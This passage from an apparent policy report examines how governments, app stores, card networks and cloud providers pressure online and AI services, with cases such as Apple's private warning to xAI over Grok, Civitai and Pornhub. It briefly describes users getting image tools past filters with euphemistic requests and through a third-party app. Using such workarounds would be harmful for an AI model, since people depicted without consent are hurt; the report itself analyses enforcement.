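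In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. Congress has not passed it.

The main technical objection to such schemes is that there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Volkswagen cheated on exhaust tests for years even though those had clear numerical limits. Developers also update their models every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new certificate. Requiring one for every update would delay security fixes, while requiring one only for major releases would let a developer make large changes in small steps. TfL's approach avoids part of this problem because it licenses the company and looks at its record, including whether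 it tells the regulator the truth. A developer that refuses all outside scrutiny would struggle to meet that standard.

### The limits of bans

People can get round a block with a VPN. Moraes threatened Brazilians who used one to reach X with fines of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day, which Brazil's bar association challenged. Most people won't go to much trouble, though, so a company can lose most of its audience even if some users get round the block. Removing an app adds another obstacle, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* notes that a VPN alone doesn't easily bring it back.

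Downloadable models are much harder to ban. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with a copy can run the model without the company. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after January 2025, while regulators in more than a dozen countries were investigating the company. This matters less for privacy, because a model running on a European server needn't send anything to China. For that reason, India's technology minister proposed hosting DeepSeek on Indian servers. But if the model itself can do something dangerous, banning the developer's website doesn't stop people from using the copies they already have.

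Blocking a service also harms its users. CBS News reports that many Brazilians moved to Threads or Bluesky, but that neither came close to replacing X's audience. When TfL first refused Uber's licence, the company said that 3.5 million Londoners used its app and 40,000 people drove for it. More than 800,000 people signed a petition in its favour. Popularity gives a company some protection against a regulator who answers to elected politicians, and it is also a fair reason to hesitate before banning a service over one fault.

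Governments also use the same power against speech they dislike. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by the president, and lifted the block after Twitter agreed to conditions that included registering in the country. A West African regional court later ruled the block unlawful. Nigeria's demands resembled Brazil's in form, so the safeguards have to come from independent courts and limits on what a government may demand in return for lifting a block.

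A company's home government may retaliate. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complained, among other things, about court orders against American social media companies. His administration then imposed sanctions on Moraes, which it lifted that December. Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026) reports that the United States told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek in October 2026. China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of breaking an understanding between the two presidents, according to Blasting News' *Cina* (2026). Brazil could withstand this pressure better than a small country that depends on American or Chinese trade.

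Some markets are also too small, or earn a company too little, for a ban to matter. DeepSeek told the AGCM that its service was free and that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so it had little Italian revenue to lose. Microsoft, a competitor, estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but low in Europe and North America. Christakis and Raj attribute some of the difference to regulation. But American chatbots are widely available in the West and restricted in several of the countries where DeepSeek does best, so it is hard to tell how much the bans contributed. An EU-wide ban would put more at stake than Italy's did, but a developer that earns its money elsewhere could still choose to give up the European market.

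## App stores

A government that bans a chatbot usually needs internet providers to enforce the ban. Apple and Google can stop new downloads of the chatbot's app themselves, in one country or worldwide, because they run the stores that supply most phone apps outside China. They don't have to prove that a developer broke the law, since every developer agrees to the store's rules on joining.

### What the stores control

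Apple and Google review each new version of an app and can reject it. They can also remove apps already in their stores. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to describe new features to reviewers, and a developer that hides one risks expulsion from the store. When an update is rejected, the previous version normally stays available, so rejection puts pressure on a developer only if it needs the update or expects removal to come next.

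The stores also display age ratings, which parental controls use to decide what a child may install. The ratings depend heavily on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Google says that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its Play Store. *Letter to Google re app age limits* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites a campaign group's finding that 90% of apps in the Play Store have the lowest rating, 3+, and none has the adults-only rating.

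Reviewers see much less of a chatbot than of an ordinary app, because the model runs on the developer's servers. xAI can change what Grok will draw without submitting anything to Apple. Grok also has a website, which neither store controls, and Apple refers dissatisfied developers to "the open Internet" in its guidelines. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, and iPhone users in the EU and Japan can use rival marketplaces. A removed app stays on phones that already have it and usually keeps working until it needs an update.

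App stores also have no control over a developer's programming interface, through which other companies build products on its model. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, tested apps that use xAI's model, Grok. Grok's own apps refused to undress women in uploaded photographs, but a small iPhone app called Uncensored AI produced a picture of a woman naked from the waist up, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. The app's developer, in Tokyo, claimed it hadn't known Grok could do this and tightened the settings. xAI didn't respond. Apple could have removed the app, but xAI could have kept selling the same model to others.

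### Apple's private warning to xAI

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, reports the senators' warning that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads.

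Apple made no public comment. It answered the senators on 30 January in a letter that became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* give the sequence:

1. After complaints and news reports, Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines. It contacted the teams behind them and demanded a plan for better moderation.
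2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. xAI submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that without further changes the app could be removed.
4. After more discussion and more changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

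All of this was done by 30 January, so it took about a month at most, whereas the European Commission took two years to fine X. Apple also got answers from a company that was sending reporters an automated insult. xAI had to show Apple what it was changing, and Apple could judge the changes and impose a penalty. That comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, except that the public heard none of it.

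The effect on Grok is harder to judge. Several governments were pressing xAI when it announced restrictions in January, such as limits on editing pictures of real people, so MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* goes too far in crediting Apple with instigating them. NBC News found in April that the number of sexualised images had fallen sharply, but it still documented dozens from the previous month. Some users had switched to requesting towels, sports bras or bunny costumes. The watchdog's tests that month suggest that xAI had blocked the crudest requests but not the subtler ones. Apple's phrase "substantially improved" doesn't show how many such pictures Apple would tolerate, or whether it tested Grok again after approving it. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, complains that Grok was still in both stores in December.

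Much less is known about what Google did. Its rules are more specific than Apple's and expressly ban apps that claim to undress people. On 14 January, 28 organisations asked its chief executive to ban Grok, in a letter published as UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026). Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* reports that Google declined to explain why the app was still in its store and still rated suitable for teenagers. No rejection or warning from Google is publicly known. It may have acted in private, as Apple did, or left enforcement to Apple, since any change xAI made on its servers would reach Android users too.

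xAI kept quiet about the warning as well. Musk had behaved differently in November 2022, when he told his followers that Apple was threatening to withhold Twitter from its store. Two days later, after meeting Apple's chief executive, he called it a misunderstanding.

### Parler's removal

Apple had demanded a moderation plan in much the same way five years earlier, with a harsher result. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and some of its users posted calls for violence around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed the app on 8 January. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan, found the answer inadequate and removed the app on 9 January. (Parler lost its web hosting the next day as well, so the stores weren't the only pressure on it.)

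Parler submitted a new version in February, but Apple rejected it because reviewers had easily found racist slurs and Nazi symbols. Apple accepted another version in April, and the app returned to iPhones on 17 May, after an absence of about four months. Google didn't readmit Parler until September 2022.

Parler changed only as much as it had to. Its iPhone app hid posts that its software had labelled as hate, but people could still read many of them on its website. A store that insists on a cleaner app can therefore get one without changing the service behind it. xAI could do the same just as easily, because it can apply different filters to Grok's app and website.

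Apple removed the app of Tumblr, a blogging site then owned by the telecoms company Verizon, in November 2018 after child abuse images got past the site's filters. Within three weeks Tumblr announced a ban on all adult content, on its website as well as in the app, and the app returned in December. Tumblr already had commercial reasons to restrict adult content, so the removal may only have hastened the ban. Four years later Tumblr relaxed the ban to allow some nudity.

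### Apps made for undressing people

Apple and Google have acted most often against "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked. They usually did so after outsiders gave them a list of the apps.

| 2026 | Who found the apps | Apps found | Apple removed | Google removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 in Apple's store, 55 in Google's | 28 | 31 |
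| April | Tech Transparency Project | 18 and 20, among top search results | 15 | 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 8 and 5 | 3, with 4 more warned | Not known |
| November | Wired | More than 400 in one network | 19 | Not known |

The January count comes from Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports the removals, most of which followed within a day or so. Outside testing clearly works here, because anyone with a phone can show what such an app does and the rule against it leaves little room for dispute.

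The removals didn't keep other such apps out. In April the Tech Transparency Project typed words like "undress" into both stores and tested the first ten results. About 40% of the apps could undress a woman or put her in revealing clothes. The stores' autocomplete suggested searches that led to more of them, and both companies had sold advertisements for such apps. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Two that had produced nudes in January now went no further than putting women in bikinis, so some developers had changed their products just enough to stay in the store.

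Apple has since tightened its rules. From June 2026, an app whose developer has no plan for dealing with content violations may face removal, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple had privately required nearly the same of xAI. In October it added that apps must prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-made ones. Another new rule targets apps that show reviewers an innocent purpose and switch on an undressing tool after approval (Rechsteiner, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, 2026). Apple already banned hidden features, so this rule mainly makes the penalty clearer. Two weeks later Wired exposed the network of more than 400 apps. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that the 19 apps Apple removed had hidden their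 tools behind ordinary features.

### DeepSeek and the Berlin regulator

Regulators have tried to use the stores against DeepSeek too. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to follow EU rules on sending personal data to China or to withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did neither. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp decided against a fine because she couldn't have enforced it in China. On 27 June her office instead notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

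The EU's Digital Services Act let her send this notice and required the stores to consider it, but not to agree with it. The app was still available in August. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that Google had said it didn't intend to remove the app and that Apple hadn't answered. Neither store appears to have removed it in Germany since.

In Italy and South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek itself had withdrawn the app, and the Korean regulator got most of the changes it wanted. Korean officials had dealt directly with DeepSeek, while Kamp was asking two American companies to settle a dispute about Chinese surveillance and European privacy law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices turn app stores into something like judges. Google had a reasonable case for refusing, since no court had ruled, but its refusal left Kamp with no quick way to reach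 a company that ignored her.

### Why small developers fall first

Apple removed 28 nudify apps almost at once, but let xAI try at least three times to fix Grok. Part of the difference is justified. An app that exists to undress people in photos has few innocent users, while most people use Grok for something else. Apple's guidelines reflect this by letting it remove, without notice, services that people use "primarily" for pornography or for objectifying real people. A small developer also rarely has lawyers who can contest a removal, or customers who will complain to Apple about it.

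App stores sometimes remove apps made by large developers. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion chatbot from the large Chinese developer MiniMax, over sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). Apple and Google acted faster against Fortnite, one of the world's most popular games. Its maker, Epic Games, added its own payment system in August 2020 to avoid their commissions, and both stores removed the game the same day. The stores can evidently act against a big company within hours when it breaks a rule that protects their income.

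Commissions are a weaker explanation for why the two companies tolerate nudify apps. The apps found in January had earned about $117 million in total. Even at the top rate of 30%, the companies' share would be about $35 million over several years, which is less than Apple's revenue for one hour. Sherman cites a much larger figure from the same watchdog, $3.9 billion, but that figure includes Grok as a nudify app. Poor screening probably explains more than greed, though a company that takes a share of the sales has less reason to pay for better screening.

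With Grok, Apple also had to consider competition law. In August 2025, Musk threatened to sue Apple for not featuring Grok or X among its recommended apps (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out rivals. A private warning was less risky than removing Grok, which would have given X and xAI another example to cite. It was also less risky than ignoring Grok, which would have weakened Apple's defence in other cases, where it argues that its commission pays for reviews that keep users safe.

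Google also had conflicting interests. Its Gemini models compete with Grok, so removing Grok could have looked like an attack on a rival. Google has held a stake in SpaceX since 2015, which gave it an indirect interest in xAI when SpaceX bought xAI in February. A judge with the same interests would have to step aside, though this doesn't prove that either store treated xAI leniently.

App stores have more reason to remove a harmful app if hosting it puts them at legal risk. In letters in July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, argued that Apple and Google were aiding and abetting illegal services by hosting nudify apps and processing their payments (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Within hours of the news, Apple announced that it had removed three of the eight apps at issue and was closing their developers' accounts, according to 9to5Mac's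 *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Sherman, who works for a feminist campaign group, wants state attorneys general to sue the stores.

### Decisions in secret and under pressure

Apple and Google can cut a developer off from most phone users without a hearing, and their rules give little guidance on when they will. Apple bans content that is "just plain creepy" and tells developers that it will know an unacceptable app when it sees one. Rules this broad let Apple act against a new kind of abuse before any legislature does, but they also let it ban almost any app.

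ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people report sightings of US immigration agents nearby. Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it, though people who already had the app could keep using it. Apple told the app's creator, Joshua Aaron, that law enforcement had said people could use it to harm officers, and cited its rule against content that targets a group. Google removed similar apps around the same time but denied that the Justice Department had asked it to. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials that December, arguing that they had used Apple to suppress lawful speech.

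The senators who wrote about Grok pointed out that Apple had acted quickly against apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement, but slowly against pictures that were probably illegal. Their letter was political pressure too, but three members of the minority party couldn't order Apple to do anything, while Bondi ran the department that was suing Apple for monopolising the smartphone market. An app store that responds to pressure will respond most readily to whoever can hurt it most, often a government rather than the people an app has harmed.

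A company may concede more readily in private. Musk might have turned a public ultimatum from Apple into a fight about censorship. But parents deciding whether to allow Grok on a child's phone in January didn't know that Apple had found it in breach of the rules. Regulators who could have used that finding didn't know either, unless Apple or the senators told them. Apple publishes yearly totals of the apps it removes, including those removed at governments' request, and EU law requires the stores to give developers reasons for a removal. Neither would have made Apple's warning to xAI public, because Apple never removed the app.

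## Card networks and payment processors

A developer that is removed from the app stores can still sell subscriptions on its own website, but it needs someone to process its customers' card payments. Visa and Mastercard, the largest card networks outside China, can block those payments without a court order, mostly by putting pressure on the seller's bank.

### From customer to merchant

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, set out how an online card payment works. Suppose someone buys a month's subscription to a chatbot:

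1. The customer gives a card number to the merchant, in this case the developer.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its own bank, known as the acquiring bank.
3. The acquiring bank passes the request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card.
4. If the issuing bank approves, the money reaches the acquiring bank a day or so later.

Many merchants use a payment processor, such as Stripe, which deals with acquiring banks for thousands of merchants at once.

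The acquiring bank is liable for what its merchants do. If a customer disputes a charge and the merchant has disappeared, the bank covers the loss. If the merchant sells something illegal, the network can penalise the bank. Krebs on Security (2012) describes the procedure. The network warns the bank, which investigates and can contest the complaint. If the bank doesn't contest it, it has to prevent further sales of that kind or pay fines that rise each time. In the worst case, the bank can lose the right to serve merchants.

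Banks pass this risk on to merchants. An ordinary shop may pay less than 2% of each sale in fees, while a merchant in a risky trade may pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and the merchant can lose that money if the bank closes its account. A bank earns only a small fee from any one merchant and could lose far more, so it has good reason to drop a doubtful one without waiting for proof.

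Every acquiring bank and processor has to follow the card networks' rules, so a merchant can't escape a rule by changing processors. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, increased its fines, and required banks to have $100 million in equity capital to sign up new online merchants in high-risk trades. In October 2021 Mastercard began requiring banks to make sure that adult websites check the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video. Mastercard also runs a list of merchants that banks have dropped for serious breaches, which other banks check before opening an account.

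### Spam and its bankers

The best measurements of how well this pressure works come from research on spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails over three months in 2010. They bought pills, fake watches and pirated software from the sites, and a card issuer helped them find out which bank had received each payment. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. (This figure reflects the volume of spam for each brand, and assumes that all sites selling a brand used the same bank, as the test purchases largely confirmed.)

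The sellers could replace almost everything else cheaply. A new web address cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies would host a site. But the researchers couldn't find any processor that would open an account in under five days, and opening one directly with a bank could take weeks. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

McCoy and colleagues then studied what happened when sellers lost their accounts. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 sales operations, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling pirated software. During this time, brand owners began complaining to the card networks about individual accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers compared these accounts with others that went out of use without a known complaint:

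| What happened at the next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller used a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove pharmacies to new banks but didn't put more of them out of business. Software sellers stopped taking orders about twice as often after a complaint, although 16 accounts is a small sample. McCoy and colleagues think this happened because one software company pursued every seller and complained about each new account as soon as it appeared. One operation told its partners in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Even a successful move was expensive,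 because the seller often left more than $1 million behind at the old bank.

The sellers who survived learned to avoid detection and complaints. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy sales carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. This also kept out customers, and one of the pharmacies' advertisers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two software sellers kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), processors working for counterfeiters had built systems to block test purchases while letting real orders through.

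### Pornhub

Until December 2020, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub, one of the world's most visited pornography sites. In a New York Times column published on 4 December, Nicholas Kristof wrote about videos of rape and child abuse on the site and asked why card companies were still working with it. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. On 8 December, Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users. Two days later, Mastercard ended payments on the site, saying it had confirmed illegal content there. Visa suspended payments while it continued investigating.

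On 14 December, ten days after the column appeared, Pornhub took down every video that hadn't come from a verified user. The number of videos on the site fell from about 13.5 million to under 3 million. People who appeared in videos without their consent had been asking Pornhub for years to remove those videos, often with little success.

The two networks do not appear to have resumed payments on Pornhub. The site survived because it is mostly free and earns much of its money from advertising. Visa and Mastercard kept handling payments for its advertising business until August 2022, when they suspended those too, days after a federal judge refused to release Visa from a lawsuit by a woman who had appeared in a video on the site as a child.

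Checking an uploader's identity doesn't show that the other people in the video agreed to it, and Pornhub didn't start requiring proof of everyone's consent until 2024. Removing a video from the site also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah accused Pornhub's owner of misleading users about its efforts against abusive material, and the company agreed to pay $5 million. The card networks got the site to change, but they never published what they had found in 2020 or made the site explain anything to the public.

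### Civitai

The clearest AI case involves Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the site, which sells memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz. LA Weekly reports that it had 23.2 million monthly visits by April 2024. It had also become a popular source of models for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

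In April 2025 payment processors demanded tighter rules from the AI site Civitai. Civitai then banned several kinds of content, including depictions of incest and self-harm, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped their creators from earning money on them. Civitai says in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) that it put the new requirements into effect within hours.

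These changes didn't satisfy the processor. Civitai announced that card payments would end on 23 May, and the processor then left a day early without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) says card payments were ending because payment companies consider AI sites with adult content high-risk and Civitai was still "outside their comfort zone". The company said it had "months of runway" and would accept bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

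On 22 May, the day it lost card payments, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explains that specialist payment companies had made this a condition of further talks. It also cites the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, which was signed that week. The law probably made the decision easier, but the payment companies set the deadline. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would seriously hamper the making of nonconsensual intimate images, at least for a while.

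Civitai had no ordinary card payments for about five months. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content, and Stripe agreed to process cards there. The main site kept its adult content (Civitai, 2025). Civitai has since changed this arrangement. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) shows that in November 2026 the company was checking listings on civitai.com for adult content while running a second site, civitai.red. Sogni, a competitor, says in its marketing that the adult content moved to civitai.red in April 2026 and that customers there can pay only in cryptocurrency.

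The payment companies got Civitai to separate its adult content from its card payments, but Civitai kept the content. Its ban on depictions of real people went further. Civitai was still scanning for celebrities' faces at the end of November 2025, six months after announcing the ban, and nothing suggests it has lifted the ban.

Users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Processors had also pushed Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, into "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are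 Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Pressure from processors therefore affected more than one company, but only those that needed card payments for this kind of content.

Civitai is also not much of a test of defiance. It published its rules, negotiated with processors and badly wanted its card payments back.

### The letter from the attorneys general

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general of American states and territories tried to put the same pressure on tools for making sexual deepfakes. They wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, which all handle payments. NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) announced these letters and others to search companies.

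Payment Expert (2025) reports that the attorneys general asked the payment firms to describe their existing controls and to be "more aggressive" in cutting off sellers. The attorneys general also pointed out that some of the tools display card and wallet logos as payment options. In their letter, as quoted by Missoula Current, they asked payment firms to look for such sellers themselves as well as acting on complaints. This would be a substantial change, because in the Pornhub case and the campaign against pirated software, someone else had to find the problem first.

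Five of the six companies didn't immediately respond when Payments Dive asked for comment. The card networks don't appear to have made any public commitment afterward, and the app stores were still finding and removing "nudify" apps more than a year later. A seller that loses its account can also reappear under another name, as the online pharmacies did.

### Developers that don't need cards

Civitai and the pill sellers got nearly all their money from small payments from the public. Many AI developers have other sources of money. Investors fund them for years before they make a profit, and advertisers and large business customers usually pay by bank transfer. Card networks have no control over investment or bank transfers.

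If a company gets 95% of its revenue through cards and loses card payments for five months, as Civitai did, it loses about 40% of a year's revenue. If it gets only 10% through cards, it loses about 4%, which an investor could cover. Pornhub's free videos and advertising protected it in the same way.

DeepSeek would lose little if it could no longer take card payments, since its chatbot is free and its Chinese customers mostly pay through Chinese services such as Alipay. xAI sells Grok subscriptions by card, but it also sells advertising on X, has raised billions of dollars from investors and is owned by SpaceX. OpenAI is more exposed than either because millions of consumers pay for ChatGPT. No frontier developer appears to have lost the ability to take card payments over harm caused by its models, so nobody knows how one would respond.

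Card networks also have commercial reasons to treat large developers leniently. Visa and Mastercard are working with AI companies, including OpenAI, on software agents that shop for their users, and in January 2025 X chose Visa as the first partner for its payment service. A bank that readily drops a small image site would be much more reluctant to drop one of these companies.

### When officials apply the pressure

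American officials can ask payment firms to drop a company, but the Constitution limits how much pressure they can apply. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried ads for prostitution. He also hinted that they could face prosecution, and both companies complied within days.

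Backpage sued, and in November 2015 a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. In *Backpage v. Dart*, the judges held that he had used threats to shut down a site that also carried lawful speech, something he couldn't have done directly. The ruling did not require the card networks to resume serving Backpage, and they don't appear to have done so. Federal authorities seized the site in 2018.

The Supreme Court took up the same question in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed banks and insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. All nine justices agreed that, if true, this would violate the right to free speech. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten them in order to punish or suppress its speech. To tell the two apart, courts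 look at:

- the wording and tone of the message;
- the official's power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the message mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

Two of the attorneys general described their shared deepfake letter in ways that fall on different sides of this line. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) presents it as an attempt to open communication and learn what the companies are doing. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warns the companies of "potential legal consequences". A warning about illegal images is still defensible, because officials may enforce the law. But if an official threatened Visa for doing any business with xAI, xAI would have a strong case.

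These limits apply only to governments. Researchers and campaign groups can urge Visa to drop a developer as forcefully as they like, and Visa is free to agree.

### Lawful games and lawful work

That freedom harms people who have done nothing illegal. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving two game shops, Steam and itch.io, because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Valve, which owns Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its processors, banks or card networks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. Some of these, including games about abuse and sexual identity, had no pornographic purpose. The site began restoring free adult games about a week later, but paid ones had to wait because Stripe wouldn't support them.

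It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard hadn't spoken to it directly but that processors and their banks had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Each company could therefore attribute the decision to another, and game makers had nobody to appeal to. Because the banks pay the fines for violations, they tend to ban more than the rule requires.

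Sex workers have had similar problems for longer. The Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey said Stripe had banned them. The association objected that Stripe was meanwhile earning money from AI sites that exploited those workers' images. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard's rules for adult sites.

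American policy has turned against "debanking", the critics' term for financial firms refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to look for firms that had done this, and telling bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason for concern. A bank that drops an AI developer now risks an inquiry, particularly if the developer's owner has friends in the administration. A complaint will therefore be more persuasive if it shows that the developer broke the law than if it shows only distasteful conduct.

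### Cryptocurrency

A company that loses card payments can ask its customers to pay in cryptocurrency, which needs no bank or card network, but most customers don't switch. In *Undermining Cybercrime* (2017), Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow. McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that pirated-software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing card payments also had no success.

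Cryptocurrency is easier to use now than it was then, and customers may put up with the trouble for something they can't buy elsewhere, but someone who wants an ordinary chatbot can choose a competitor that takes cards. Civitai's adult site was still operating in November 2026, apparently on cryptocurrency alone, but the company hasn't said how many of its paying customers it kept.

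## Cloud hosting, data centres and power

A developer may manage without card payments, but it cannot run a frontier model without thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity. The developer rarely controls all of this itself.

| What the developer needs | Who can withdraw it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other makers, or governments through export controls | Chips already delivered keep working |
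| Rented data centres | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Contracts, and sometimes a stake in the developer |
| Protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic | Cloudflare and its competitors | The developer can often switch within days |
| Electricity from the grid | The local utility | Utilities generally have to serve customers who pay |
| Permits for its own generators | Environmental regulators and courts | They can act on pollution, but not on what a chatbot writes |
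| Sales through other companies' clouds | The company that resells the model | The developer can still sell directly |

Chips are the hardest of these to replace, but a supplier can only refuse to sell more of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips of a type that the United States barred from export to China in October 2023. The ban did not stop DeepSeek from using the chips it already had. Nvidia also has little reason to stop supplying xAI, because it is an investor in the company.

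### Losing a cloud account

Amazon removed Parler, the social network, from its cloud late on 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. Over the previous weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and concluded that Parler couldn't keep such posts off the site. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to take it back. The site stayed offline until 15 February, when it returned with a smaller host, SkySilk.

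Losing Amazon's hosting hurt Parler faster than its removal from the app stores, because it cut off existing users too. But Amazon set no terms for a return, so Parler looked for another host instead of trying to satisfy Amazon. In September 2022 Parler's owner bought a cloud company, which made it less dependent on other cloud providers.

Microsoft withdrew services from a much more powerful customer. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli news outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier and found no evidence of misuse. After the report it ordered a second review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft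 said it had found support for parts of the reporting in its own business records, without looking at the customer's data.

The case shows that a cloud company can act within seven weeks on evidence from outsiders, even when the customer explains nothing. But the surveillance may have continued. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon instead.

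### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

The best measurements of what happens when many suppliers drop a site come from Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender and autistic people. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, studied a 2022 campaign against it. They had been copying the forum's public posts for years, which gave them a reliable record of its activity before the campaign. Their data included 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, messages from the forum's Telegram channels, and estimates of the traffic to its six main web addresses.

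In August 2022 a Canadian activist whom forum members had targeted asked the public to press Cloudflare to stop protecting the site. The suppliers then withdrew one after another:

1. Cloudflare left on 3 September. Posting fell by about 20%, but the forum stayed online at a Russian address, and worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold.
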